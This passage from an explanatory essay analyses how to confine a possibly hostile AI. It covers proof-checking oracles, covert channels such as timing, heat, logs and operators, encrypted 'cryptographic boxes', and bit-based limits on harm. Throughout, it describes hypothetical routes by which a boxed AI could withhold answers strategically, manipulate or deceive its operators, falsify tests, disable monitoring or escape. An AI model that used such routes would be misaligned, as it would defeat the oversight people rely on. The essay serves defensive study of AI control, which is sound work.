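Engineers can restrict the AI's choice much further by releasing only answers that a simple program has verified. Arbital describes an oracle that proves theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. People choose the theorem in advance. In the version in the post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, the AI sends its proof only to a checking program. The program discards the proof and reports one bit, which tells people whether it received a valid proof.

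If a proof checker works correctly, even a hostile AI can't get it to approve a false proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) presents this property as a major reason for hope, because people can check a proof precisely, whatever the goals of the AI that produced it.

A hostile AI can still withhold a proof, but on a single question this does much less damage than a wrong treatment. The doctor's cure rate fell from 50% to 10% because the AI could give false answers. A reader who acts only on a "valid" result, and otherwise carries on as if there were no oracle, is no worse off if the AI withholds a proof. Acting on a true answer can still be harmful. The post on pivotal acts lists breaking cryptographic systems among the things such an oracle could do. But the people who chose the question are responsible for that harm, and the AI could only have refused to help.

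Silence becomes more useful to the AI when people ask several questions. Suppose a steel bridge and a concrete bridge can both carry a given load, and engineers ask the AI for a proof for each. If the AI gives only one proof, it chooses which bridge they build. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this kind of strategic silence a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests replacing any AI that seems to be withholding answers, or committing in advance to which question will follow each response. The second remedy works only if people can plan all their questions before hearing any answers.

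Arbital argues that the theorem-proving oracle may be safe but wouldn't be decisive. Nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. Arbital's entry describes the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that can't be used to manipulate the operators but still carries information important enough to change larger events.

This is a much higher standard than usefulness, and *AGI Ruin* explains why Yudkowsky wanted one. A sponge is also very safe, he wrote, but building a sponge doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later. He thought somebody would have to use an AI to perform a *pivotal act*, an action powerful enough to prevent this, and that no AI weak enough to be safe could do it. If he was right, nobody can rely on a theorem-proving box to protect the world from other AIs, but a company can still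 find the box very useful for proving that its chip designs are correct.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* tries to meet the objection by extracting whole designs through the checker. People could ask whether any design that meets their specification can be written in fewer than n bits, varying n until they know the shortest possible length. They could then ask whether any such design of that length begins with 0, and continue one bit at a time. This procedure picks out the alphabetically first of the shortest designs. Only one design fits that description, so the AI must either help to reveal it or fail to answer.

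The method also needs a proof when the answer is "no", so the post uses *interactive proofs*, in which the checker questions the AI repeatedly and makes random choices that the AI can't see. The checker will almost certainly catch an AI defending a false claim. In principle, interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time. According to the post, it's unclear how much extra work the AI would have to do.

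If Alice used this method, the AI could no longer pick the battery that catches fire. But if her specification didn't mention fires, the first design in alphabetical order might still catch fire by chance. The post acknowledges that the main obstacle is that the problems people most want to solve lack mathematical definitions. According to the post, software designed to a specification is clearly possible but probably not decisive. Molecular-scale manufacturing would be decisive, but the post leaves open whether anyone could specify it.

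### From some influence to unlimited power

The value-of-information argument proves that an AI with useful answers has some influence. Several writers make much stronger claims. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Chalmers wrote that an AI far beyond human intelligence would get out if it communicated with people and wanted to leave. Yudkowsky claimed in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently capable AI with any "medium-bandwidth" channel to the world would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that once people let an AI affect the world to make use of it, they lose the safety of confinement.

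These conclusions need more premises. The first is that some sequence of permitted answers leads to great power, given what the readers will do with them. No such sequence exists for the doctor who only chooses between two approved treatments, or for the theorem checker if people use its results only to decide which theorem to put in a textbook. Alice's case meets this premise much more easily than the doctor's, because she will build whatever passes her tests. Yudkowsky's main example of a takeover starts with access to the internet. He also allowed that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, and based his pessimism about boxes on how complicated and poorly understood human minds are.

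The AI must also know enough about the outside world to find the right sequence, and it must have a reason to use it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an agent as having an incentive to control something only if it can control it and is interested in doing so. We can infer from the value of the answers that the AI can influence the reader's decision, but not what the AI wants.

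People must then fail to stop the plan in time. A takeover that needs many steps gives them many chances to notice, as the doctor would notice a run of deaths. Yudkowsky replied that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous can hide its intentions until it's too late, and that people won't get a second try after a fatal mistake. That is plausible for an AI whose designs nobody can check, but whether it holds depends on how capable the AI is and how closely people are watching.

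Even if all of this is possible, a box isn't necessarily useless. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where an AI might threaten humanity's existence. Yudkowsky set a much lower bar, writing that he would accept a powerful AI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A box that reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would leave the AI with some power but prevent nine out of ten catastrophes.

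## Listing the channels and closing them

A boxed AI may be able to affect the outside world in many ways besides its approved answers, and anyone judging a claim about the box has to look for them. Computer scientists have searched ordinary software for such channels since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how people can run a program they don't trust on data they want to keep secret. Most of his advice also applies to an AI box.

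### A bill that can carry a secret

Lampson described a *customer* who uses a *service*, a program that belongs to somebody else. Suppose the service calculates income tax, and the customer doesn't want the program's owner to learn her income. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program can hide information in the amount. If a bill can be any whole number of cents from $10.00 to $20.23, there are 1,024 possible amounts, so one bill can carry 10 bits, enough to identify which of about a thousand income brackets the customer is in.

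If the program calculates the customer's tax wrongly, she has the wrong result as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. *Storage channels* are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as files. *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill, are supposed to carry some information to the owner, but the program can make them carry more. *Covert channels* are not meant to carry information. Lampson's example was the program's effect on the speed of a computer it shares with other programs. A program can use even a tiny effect to send a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly, so only an effect of exactly zero prevents this.

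The simplest remedy is total isolation, where the program never calls another program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if the customer trusts them or confines them too. He also required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it can't save anything from one use to the next.

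For the bill and the covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into them. She works out the bill from published prices, and the owner can only accept or reject the job. The operating system must make the program's visible behaviour match what she specified, for instance by slowing the program down. Lampson warned that this might take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, an alternative that takes fewer is to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

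Masking works well for the delay before a boxed AI's answer. Suppose the AI can answer yes or no at any time within an hour, and the reader can measure the delay to the nearest second. There are 3,600 possible delays, so the delay can carry almost 12 bits, while the answer carries one. If the box holds every answer until the hour is up, the delay carries no information.

Nobody can mask the answer itself this way, because a reader who could specify it in advance would have no reason to ask the question. Schroeder de Witt (2026) describes a similar difficulty with the bill in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. A customer who can check only that the bill is roughly plausible can't produce it herself, so the program keeps some freedom to choose the amount. Schroeder de Witt also argues that even a channel with very little capacity may allow great harm if the sender can choose what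 to send.

### From Lampson's service to a boxed AI

The leaks Lampson describes require someone outside who is waiting to receive the secret. A boxed AI may have no such accomplice, but it can still affect the world. It can act through a reader who follows a bad recommendation without knowing that the AI is using them, or cause a fire by overheating, even if nobody reads its output. The judge therefore has to look for effects as well as messages.

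In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) aimed to define the confinement problem for AI in response to Chalmers's argument about leakproof worlds, and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He thought long-term, secure confinement was unlikely to be possible, but hoped the protocol might delay harm from superintelligent AI while letting people benefit from it, and give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. His later paper, *The AI containment problem*, gives an AI's control over a cooling fan as an example of a covert channel that designers might not anticipate.

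James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy then turned to the software that a container would need. Their requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem*, such as accurate displays and working alarms, protect the people running tests as well as the world outside. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* therefore treat an *air gap*, a physical disconnection from the internet, as insufficient. An AI behind an air gap might still falsify its test results, disable the monitoring, or alter the hardware to leave something behind after the test.

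They also found that every major sandboxing product they examined had had critical security flaws within the previous two years. They therefore recommended several layers of different kinds of protection, with alarms in the outer layers. If each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 cases. But if both layers rely on the same graphics driver, one flaw in it could defeat both, and the chance of both failing could be close to 1%. The *Guidelines* single out graphics drivers as a considerable risk because they are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware.

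More protection usually makes the AI slower or harder to use. Babcock and his co-authors distinguished three levels of containment by what researchers would put up with:

| Level | Cost to the researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little effort or inconvenience | Firewalls, ordinary sandboxes |
| Medium | Higher costs, but of the same order of magnitude | Special hardware, outside supervision, no memory of the researchers between runs |
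| Heavy | Very high costs in speed and usefulness | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers, encrypted computation, a very inaccessible data centre |

They reserved "heavy" for containment with strong theoretical reasons to trust it even against a superintelligence. But they expected a team that used it to fall behind its competitors, and they worried that researchers might disable an important protection because it got in the way of their work. A judge should therefore examine the box as people use it every day, which may differ from the documented design.

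### Seven classes of outward channel

The table lists the classes of channels a judge needs to check. The last column gives the usual ways to close or narrow each one.

| Class | What can vary | How builders can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outputs | Content, wording, format, and the choice among correct answers | Permit fewer different answers |
| Timing and size | The delay before an answer, and its length | Fix both in advance |
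| Physical emissions | Heat, power consumption, sound, light and radio waves | Use shielding and keep the workload constant |
| Crashes and silence | Whether the AI finishes, fails or triggers an alarm | Send a default answer after any failure |
| Logs and inspection | Whatever people or programs record about the AI's internal state | Fix what the system records, and limit who reads it |
| Shared resources | The load on shared equipment, and anything left behind after a run | Use separate equipment and erase it between runs |
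| People | What staff, visitors and outsiders do because of the AI | Restrict contact and train the staff |

Several of these measures have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Suppose an AI has to answer yes or no, and the box prints "failed" after a crash. If the AI can cause a crash, it has a third possible answer. The builders could remove that answer by printing "no" after a crash, but then the reader can't tell whether "no" is the AI's conclusion or the result of a crash.

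*Tripwires*, programs that shut the AI down when they detect suspicious behaviour, involve a similar compromise. If a tripwire sends the staff a full account of what it found, an AI that expects this can decide what they will read. According to the *Guidelines*, research on how people respond to a boxed AI suggests that tripwires might need to censor the details. The staff would then know that something went wrong but have less information to help them fix it.

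People also inspect a boxed AI to find out whether it is safe, so closing that channel completely would defeat one of the main purposes of the box. In slides on containment, Babcock advised that information is safer to look at if the AI has less direct control over it. For example, an AI has much less control over the total number of calculations in a run than over a written explanation of its reasoning. Babcock also considered publishing an AI's outputs much riskier than showing them to its developers.

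Many of the people around the box never read the AI's answers. An employee could release the AI deliberately for ideological reasons, and a valuable prototype could attract spies. The *Guidelines* also mention people who don't understand the consequences of technical actions such as plugging something in. Only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so the builders can screen and train them carefully, but the AI might try to deceive them in extremely clever ways.

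### Channels into the box

Information that enters the box can help an AI steer the outside world. Davidad's remedy was to run the AI as a pure mathematical function, so that it can't sense its surroundings. For machine learning, engineers also have to ensure that parallel calculations always happen in the same order. He thought they could do this on graphics processors without noticeable loss of speed.

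If the engineers succeed, the AI can learn about the outside only from its own code and the data they give it. That is a major improvement, because they can examine both. The *Guidelines* make a similar point about secrecy. Security engineers normally distrust any system whose safety depends on outsiders not knowing how it works, since attackers can usually find out, but the builders of a box control everything the AI learns from.

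The weakness is that people produced the code and the data, so both contain clues about them. A list of unsolved mathematical problems shows what the questioners can't yet prove and which subjects interest them. Numbers written in base ten suggest that the people who write them have ten fingers. The program's rounding reflects a standard that hardware makers chose. An AI doesn't need a clock or a microphone to find these clues, and removing randomness doesn't remove them.

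A deterministic sandbox can therefore prevent the AI from learning anything beyond its code and data, but it can't guarantee that the code and data reveal nothing. Even the Go games that meet davidad's condition on inputs contain a clue, because the choice of Go comes from human culture.

Experts disagree about how much an AI could work out from small clues. Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligence could learn much about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that knowledge requires a great deal of gradual observation. The *Guidelines* discuss both views and conclude that existing theory can't settle the practical question. A judge who has to rely on the AI's ignorance should therefore treat small clues as a risk, especially if the AI is highly capable.

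An AI can infer more from a series of questions than from a single one. If engineers ask how to build a bridge and then ask how to make the same bridge cheaper, the AI can infer that they took its first answer seriously. Following Lampson's memoryless rule, the builders can restart the AI from the same saved state for each question, so that it can't compare the new question with an earlier one. They still have to keep the content of earlier answers out of the new question.

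Keeping an AI ignorant can also conflict with other ways of making it safe. Some researchers want to teach AIs what people value, which requires information about people's preferences. The *Guidelines* warn that this information would also help an AI manipulate people. It may be possible to choose examples that are useful for teaching but not for manipulation, though the *Guidelines* leave this to future research.

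### Christiano's cryptographic box

Christiano's 2010 post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes using fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to close most outward channels at once. FHE lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy example shows how this is possible for addition. The owner of the numbers 3 and 5 hides them by adding the secret numbers 40 and 17, which gives 43 and 22. A stranger adds these and returns 65. The owner subtracts 57, the sum of the secret numbers, and gets 8. The stranger has done the addition without learning either of the original numbers. FHE uses much more complicated mathematics to allow any calculation, including running an entire program. Anyone can use a *public key* to encrypt data and calculate with it, but reading the result requires a *secret key*.

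Christiano's aim was to get an AI with good goals out of one that might be hostile. The procedure works as follows:

1. People write an automatic test that recognises an acceptable result. In Christiano's version, the result is the code of a new AI, and the test checks that its goals are "friendly", or good for people.
2. They encrypt the boxed AI and the data it needs, and keep the secret key away from the computer that will run it, the *host*.
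3. The host runs the encrypted AI using only the public key. Everything the AI produces stays encrypted.
4. After a set time, the host destroys the AI. It then runs the test on the encrypted result.
5. The holder of the secret key decrypts one bit, which shows whether the result passed. If it failed, nobody decrypts anything else.
6. If it passed, the host runs the new AI, also under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only the new AI's message.

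For other problems, the key holder could simply decrypt an answer that passed its test.

The argument that the host's behaviour reveals nothing is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the boxed AI could make the host noticeably warmer whenever it chose. Someone could then use a thermometer to distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program without the secret key. Good encryption makes that infeasible. So although the temperature may vary with the encrypted numbers, the AI can't control those variations in a way anyone could detect.

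Encryption also closes the timing channel. According to Kun (2024), a program under FHE must run at least as many instructions on an easy input as on the hardest one, because finishing early would reveal that the input was easy. If a program searches a million entries and the third is the right one, the host must still go through all the others.

The same argument covers the host's power consumption, its load on shared equipment, and any logs it keeps, because they can depend only on encrypted data. Until the key holder decrypts something, the AI has very close to zero control over anything outside the box. The capacity of these channels isn't exactly zero, because the guarantee rules out only differences that a feasible calculation could detect.

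These protections prevent the staff from seeing what the AI is doing. The staff can't inspect its internal state for signs of deception, and any tripwire also has to run under encryption.

### What encryption leaves open

The decrypted answer is still a channel. Christiano acknowledged that if a problem has several correct solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give them. Encryption would not stop an AI from giving Alice the battery that catches fire.

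Christiano's original version depends entirely on the friendliness test. He accepted that certifying an AI as friendly was probably incredibly difficult, but thought it would be easier than building a friendly AI. A sceptic in the comments thought people were very unlikely to learn to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. A defender replied that the superintelligence could write the proof and people would only have to check it, but conceded that defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. The sceptic's objection is much weaker for a problem with a single answer that a simple program can verify.

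The key holder is another weak point. Christiano warned that calculations with the secret key usually leak some data as radiation, and a sufficiently powerful AI might recover it. *FHE can't save us*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that whoever holds the key also decides whether to release a superintelligence. It suggests dividing the key among several countries or institutions, so that a minimum number of them must agree before anything can be decrypted. This protects against one dishonest key holder, but the AI could still give an answer that persuades them all.

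Finally, the encryption has to be secure against the best available codebreaker, which may be an AI. FHE relies on mathematical problems with no known efficient solution. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* discusses two attacks that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos produced in 2026, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. These attacks make it harder to assume that human codebreakers have already found the important weaknesses, although neither was on FHE. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* proposes a version of the box meant to avoid this problem, but it works only on quantum computers.

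### What encrypted computation costs

FHE is slow partly because the host has to do the worst-case amount of work, and partly because the encrypted operations take a lot of computation. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a scheme called CKKS, in which an encrypted value can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the host must refresh it. This refresh, called *bootstrapping*, is slow and makes the result slightly less accurate.

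Estimates of the slowdown vary with the hardware and the type of calculation. Kun estimated a factor of at least a million for a simple approach on an ordinary processor. *ABC-FHE* (Yune, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000 times as much computation as for unencrypted data.

*Cachemir* (2026) reports that its system, running Llama 3 8B under encryption on graphics processors, took 1.61 minutes to generate one token, which is a word or part of a word. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. If the unencrypted model produces 50 tokens a second, the encrypted one is nearly 5,000 times slower. Llama 3 8B is also a small model from 2024, far less capable than the AIs that people most want to box.

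A full cryptographic box would probably need more computation than these figures indicate. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which only the user's data is encrypted and the host can read the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Christiano's box encrypts the AI too, so the host would have to multiply encrypted numbers together much more often, which takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by one the host can read.

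Better hardware will help. Intel demonstrated an FHE chip called Heracles in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that it was 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor at the mathematical operations used in FHE. That comparison doesn't cover a complete language model. Adding processors can slow the computation, because they have to exchange large amounts of data. *TurboFHE* (2026) found that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight graphics processors than on four in the same kind of workstation.

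*FHE can't save us* concludes that the computational overhead makes cryptographic boxing infeasible for the foreseeable future. Its formula overstates this overhead by doubling it with every additional step the host must do in sequence. If that were right, nobody could have run Llama 3 under encryption. Bootstrapping prevents this growth by letting the calculation continue after each refresh. But the post's economic argument doesn't depend on the formula. Even if breakthroughs reduced the slowdown to a factor of ten, a company would need ten times as much computing power to train the same AI, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

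For now, cryptographic boxing is realistic for a small model that has hours or days to solve a problem with a checkable answer. A company that claims to run a leading AI entirely under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) should have to explain how it pays for the computation.

### Channels missing from the list

Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. One of his examples shows why. Many computers lock a file while a program is using it, so that another program can't change it at the same time. Other programs can tell whether the file is locked, so a program can use the lock to send them one bit. An engineer who listed only the files and their contents would miss this channel.

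Every list of channels depends on a model of the machine. A model that describes the computer as a set of instructions leaves out heat, and one that includes heat may still leave out the technician who responds to a temperature alarm. A formal proof of isolation has the same limitation, because it applies only to what the model contains. The *Guidelines* mention power consumption and messages hidden in images, and add that there are presumably other routes nobody has thought of yet.

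Christiano's box is valuable partly because it needs a much shorter list of channels. A leak from the host that nobody anticipated is still useless to the AI if it depends only on encrypted data. The judge can concentrate on what the encryption doesn't protect: the inputs before encryption, the secret key, the decrypted answer and the people who read it.

An ordinary box has no such protection against an omission, so it matters who made and checked the list. The *Guidelines* quote a rule, popularized by the security expert Bruce Schneier, that anyone can invent a security system he himself cannot break. They recommend careful review by many independent experts. Even Lampson credited his two subtlest examples, the file locks and the effect on the computer's speed, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

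## Measuring the channels: what a limit in bits guarantees

Builders can rarely close every channel, so they often promise instead that no more than a certain number of bits will leave the box, however the AI behaves. Such a limit does guarantee something about harm, but exactly what it guarantees also depends on how likely the harm would be if the messages were random.

### From bits to a probability of harm

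A *transcript* is everything that leaves the box during a session, including the answers, their timing and any crashes. If the box permits N different transcripts, each one carries at most k = log₂ N bits, because k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities.

Now replace the AI with a generator that picks one of the N transcripts at random. Whichever transcript the AI would have chosen, the generator picks the same one with probability 1/N. When it does, the readers see exactly what the AI would have shown them, and events outside take the same course. The generator therefore causes any harm H at least 1/N times as often as the AI does. Since N = 2^k, this means that

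P_AI(H) ≤ 2^k × P₀(H)

Here P_AI(H) is the probability of the harm when the AI chooses the transcript, and P₀(H) is its probability under the random-output baseline.

The proof assumes nothing about the AI's intelligence, knowledge or goals, so the limit also holds for a superintelligence that wants to cause the harm and knows exactly how. The limit holds for every harm at once, including harms nobody has thought of, though each harm has its own baseline.

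The table shows the limit for a harm that random transcripts would cause once in a billion sessions.

| Bits in the transcript | Possible transcripts | Highest probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Two in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About one in a million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About one in a thousand |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | No limit |

At 30 bits the formula gives a number slightly above 1, which rules nothing out.

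An AI can sometimes reach the limit exactly, for example when it knows the only sequence of 20 yes-or-no answers that leads to its release. If several transcripts cause the harm, random transcripts cause it more often, so the AI can't multiply the baseline by as much.

A judge can also use the formula to work out how many questions to allow. Suppose the judge wants to keep the chance of harm below one in a million, and the baseline for the whole session is one in a billion. The session can then have at most 1,000 possible transcripts, which allows nine yes-or-no questions. If the AI may also answer "undetermined", the limit is six.

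### Mistakes in applying the limit

The limit can be wrong if the transcript leaves something out. Suppose the box doesn't mask the delay before each answer, and each delay can carry almost 12 bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can then carry about 256 bits instead of 20, and a limit of one in a thousand no longer holds.

Another mistake is to feed random messages into a filter instead of choosing at random among its outputs. Suppose the AI can write a million different messages, and the filter turns one of them into "no" and all the others into "yes". Only one bit leaves the box. If a tester feeds in random messages, "no" will come out on average once in a million attempts, but the AI can produce it at will. The tester should instead choose between "yes" and "no" at random, which gives a baseline of one half for anything that "no" would cause.

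The readers must also treat the random messages as genuine. If they know a session is a test, they may ignore a recommendation that they would follow from the real AI, and the measured baseline will be too low.

### How quickly bits add up

If one session permits 2^a transcripts and the next permits 2^b, the two together permit 2^(a+b). Bits therefore add over questions, and each additional yes-or-no answer doubles the limit on harm. Restarting the AI between questions may make it harder to coordinate its answers, but it doesn't change the number of possible transcripts.

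Ordinary text uses up any reasonable allowance almost immediately. An answer of 2,000 characters, about a page, with 64 possible symbols for each character, carries six bits per character, or 12,000 bits in total. The multiplier 2^12,000 has more than 3,600 digits. A filter that permitted only sensible English would reduce the number of bits considerably, but even at one bit per character the page would carry 2,000 bits.

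An AI that chooses its text could do harm with a single page, even though random text is nearly always gibberish. Suppose a harm happens only if the answer begins with one particular 100-character message. A random generator would produce that message once in 2^600 attempts, which in practice means never. But an AI that knows the message needs only 600 bits to send it, and the page has room for 20 times as many.

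Bits also add up across readers. An AI that tells each of a million doctors which of two treatments to use sends a million bits in total. Only the bit about one patient may matter for harm to that patient, but if a harm requires many patients to fall ill on the same day, the judge has to count all the bits that could contribute to it.

### Why average information can understate the risk

The k in the formula comes from the number of possible transcripts. Using a channel's capacity instead, which is also measured in bits, can give a false limit. The lamp in the earlier example has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, and random symbols light it half the time. With k = 0.53, the formula gives a limit of about 72%, but the AI can light the lamp 90% of the time by printing 1.

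Capacity in this sense, *Shannon capacity*, is based on average uncertainty, and an average can hide a serious risk. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) showed this for programs that leak secrets. For example, two programs might each hold a random 64-bit secret. One reveals the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise reveals almost nothing. The other always reveals the last nine bits.

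By the usual measure, the program that always reveals nine bits leaks slightly more than the program that sometimes reveals everything, which leaks only about 8.2 bits on average. Yet someone who sees the first program's output and gets one guess at the secret has only about a one in 36 quadrillion chance of being right. With the second program, the chance is one in eight.

Smith therefore proposed starting from the probability that an adversary's best single guess is right, which he called the *vulnerability* V. The *min-entropy* of the secret is log₂(1/V), and the leakage is how much the program's output reduces it. The 64-bit secret starts with a min-entropy of 64 bits. After the program that sometimes reveals everything has run, the adversary has about a one in eight chance of guessing the secret, which corresponds to three bits, so the program leaks about 61 bits. The other program still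 leaks nine bits.

Smith also proved that if every value of the secret is equally likely and the program makes no random choices, its min-entropy leakage is exactly the logarithm of N, the number of different outputs it can give. The leakage can't be higher, for the same reason as with the box. Someone who hasn't seen the output can pick one of the N outputs at random and make the guess they would have made after seeing it. They pick the real output with probability 1/N, so seeing it can multiply their chance of guessing the secret by at most N.

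This guarantee extends beyond guessing a whole secret. An adversary might also gain from guessing only part of the secret, getting close to it, or guessing it within several tries. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier result, the Miracle Theorem, that covers any such aim if the gain can be scored between 0 and 1. The leakage for that aim is never more than the channel's *min-capacity*, which is its largest min-entropy leakage across all possible initial probabilities of the secret.

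The min-capacity of the lamp channel is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of two probabilities, the highest with which the AI can turn the lamp on and the highest with which it can keep it off. Both are 0.9, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. Multiplying the baseline of one half by 1.8 gives 90%, which is exactly what the AI can achieve. Alvim and colleagues note that min-capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity, and that the two are equal for channels without randomness.

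Depending on the sequence of questions, the number of possible transcripts can be much smaller than adding up bits suggests. Smith compared guessing a password with finding a number by asking whether it is above or below chosen values. Each test gives one yes-or-no answer, but a correct password guess leaves nothing to find out, so 20 guesses have only 21 possible outcomes, while 20 well-chosen comparisons have about a million.

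The same idea applies to a boxed AI. Suppose people submit 20 theorems in a fixed order and end the session as soon as the AI proves one. The AI can choose only which theorem to prove, if any, so there are 21 possible transcripts and the session carries about 4.4 bits. If a random choice among these 21 would cause a harm once in a billion sessions, the AI can cause it at most once in about 48 million sessions.

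### Quantilizers

An AI's designers can build a similar multiplication into how it makes decisions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI called a *quantilizer*. Instead of taking the action it rates highest, it takes a random action from, for example, the top 10% of a base distribution, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action.

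According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of the base distribution has at most 10 times the expected harm of that distribution. Discarding the other 90% makes each remaining action at most 10 times as likely as before. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. If people would cause an accident once in a million attempts, the top-10% quantilizer would cause one at most once in 100,000.

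A limit of ten bits gives about the same guarantee as a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 0.1% of its distribution, since 2^10 is 1,024. But the box enforces the limit on bits, so it works even if the AI is trying to do as much damage as possible. A quantilizer is safe only if the AI really does choose at random, which its builders may have no way to check.

The base distribution matters because random actions by competent people are much more useful than random strings of text. Builders can combine this advantage with a limit on bits. Suppose one in 1,000 of the battery designs that pass Alice's tests catches fire, and she no longer lets the AI write the design. Instead, an ordinary program picks eight designs at random from those that pass, and the AI can only name one of the eight. The chance that any of them is dangerous is about 0.8%, so the chance that the AI picks a dangerous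 one can't be higher than that. With a list of 1,024 designs, the limit would be about 64%.

MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and do badly in repeated games, where an agent acts many times. It also mentioned problems where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a harm requires ten particular actions in a row, and the AI chooses each one from the top 10%, the harm could become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

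### The thresholds of 1985

Security engineers have long had official figures for how much a covert channel may carry. The US Department of Defense (1985) issued a standard for evaluating secure computer systems, and its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* contains three thresholds:

- A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second has a "high" rate. Systems that handle classified or sensitive information at several levels of secrecy should not contain such channels.
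- A channel that carries less than one bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may carry more than one bit in ten seconds.

These figures were based on terminal speeds and the drawbacks of closing slow channels, and had little to do with how much damage a given number of bits could cause. Many terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits per second, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. Slow channels were often a basic part of a system's design, and closing them could be expensive or slow the system for legitimate users.

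A rate of one bit per second amounts to 86,400 bits a day. This protects some secrets, since a ten-megabyte file would take about two and a half years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes. A boxed AI could send the equivalent of the 12,000-bit page in three hours and 20 minutes. If the baseline probability of a harm is one in a billion, the rate no longer guarantees any limit on that probability after 30 seconds, or after five minutes at one bit every ten seconds.

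The thresholds were meant for systems that might leak secrets, and they don't transfer to an AI that chooses what to send. The idea of a covert channel transfers more easily. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993) explains that it applies both to rules that protect secrets and to rules that protect integrity by keeping untrusted information from affecting trusted systems, which are the kind a box needs.

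The same guide leaves out covert channels that only administrators or operators can exploit, using software the system trusts. Anyone in those jobs who wanted to leak secrets would usually have easier ways. But in an AI box, an honest operator can pass on the AI's influence without meaning to, so a judge has to include the operators.

Designers still rely on reducing the rate of covert channels. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system for AI agents and accept that it cannot eliminate these channels. Their system would group requests into fixed time windows, pad messages to standard sizes and restrict some outputs to templates. They hope to leave so little capacity that the channels are "difficult to exploit in practice".

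Their design doesn't depend on this alone. It also requires human confirmation for high-risk actions such as transferring money. That can prevent harm even if the instruction takes only one bit, provided the person can tell which transfers are safe.

### The strategic confinement problem

Schroeder de Witt challenges the assumption that leaking little information does little harm. In what he calls the *strategic confinement problem*, the program that handles a secret and the outsider who receives its messages can both reason about what to communicate. A strategic sender can use its few bits to send whatever would do the most damage.

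In Lampson's example, a tax program can hide information about a customer in her bill. Her records might contain 10,000 bits, and if the program leaked one at random, its owner would probably learn nothing important. But the most damaging fact might be whether she is about to default on a loan, and the program could reveal that by billing an odd number of cents if she is and an even number if she isn't. This leak stays within a limit of one bit per bill, so the limit doesn't protect her from it.

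This works only if the owner knows what an odd number means. The two programs might have agreed on a code in advance, but Schroeder de Witt argues that they may not need to. Two people who have to meet in Paris, and can't discuss where, might both go to the Eiffel Tower because it is the obvious place. Game theorists call such a choice a *Schelling point*. If both programs know that a loan default is the most valuable fact in a tax record, they need the channel only to send the answer, not to agree on the subject.

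A limit on information supports a conclusion about harm, according to Schroeder de Witt, if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. *The sender isn't strategic.* An ordinary tax program has no reason to prefer a damaging fact to a harmless one. Nobody can assume this about a highly capable AI whose goals are unknown.
2. *The sender and receiver can't coordinate on a harmful fact.* They lack the shared knowledge or conventions they would need to settle on the same one.
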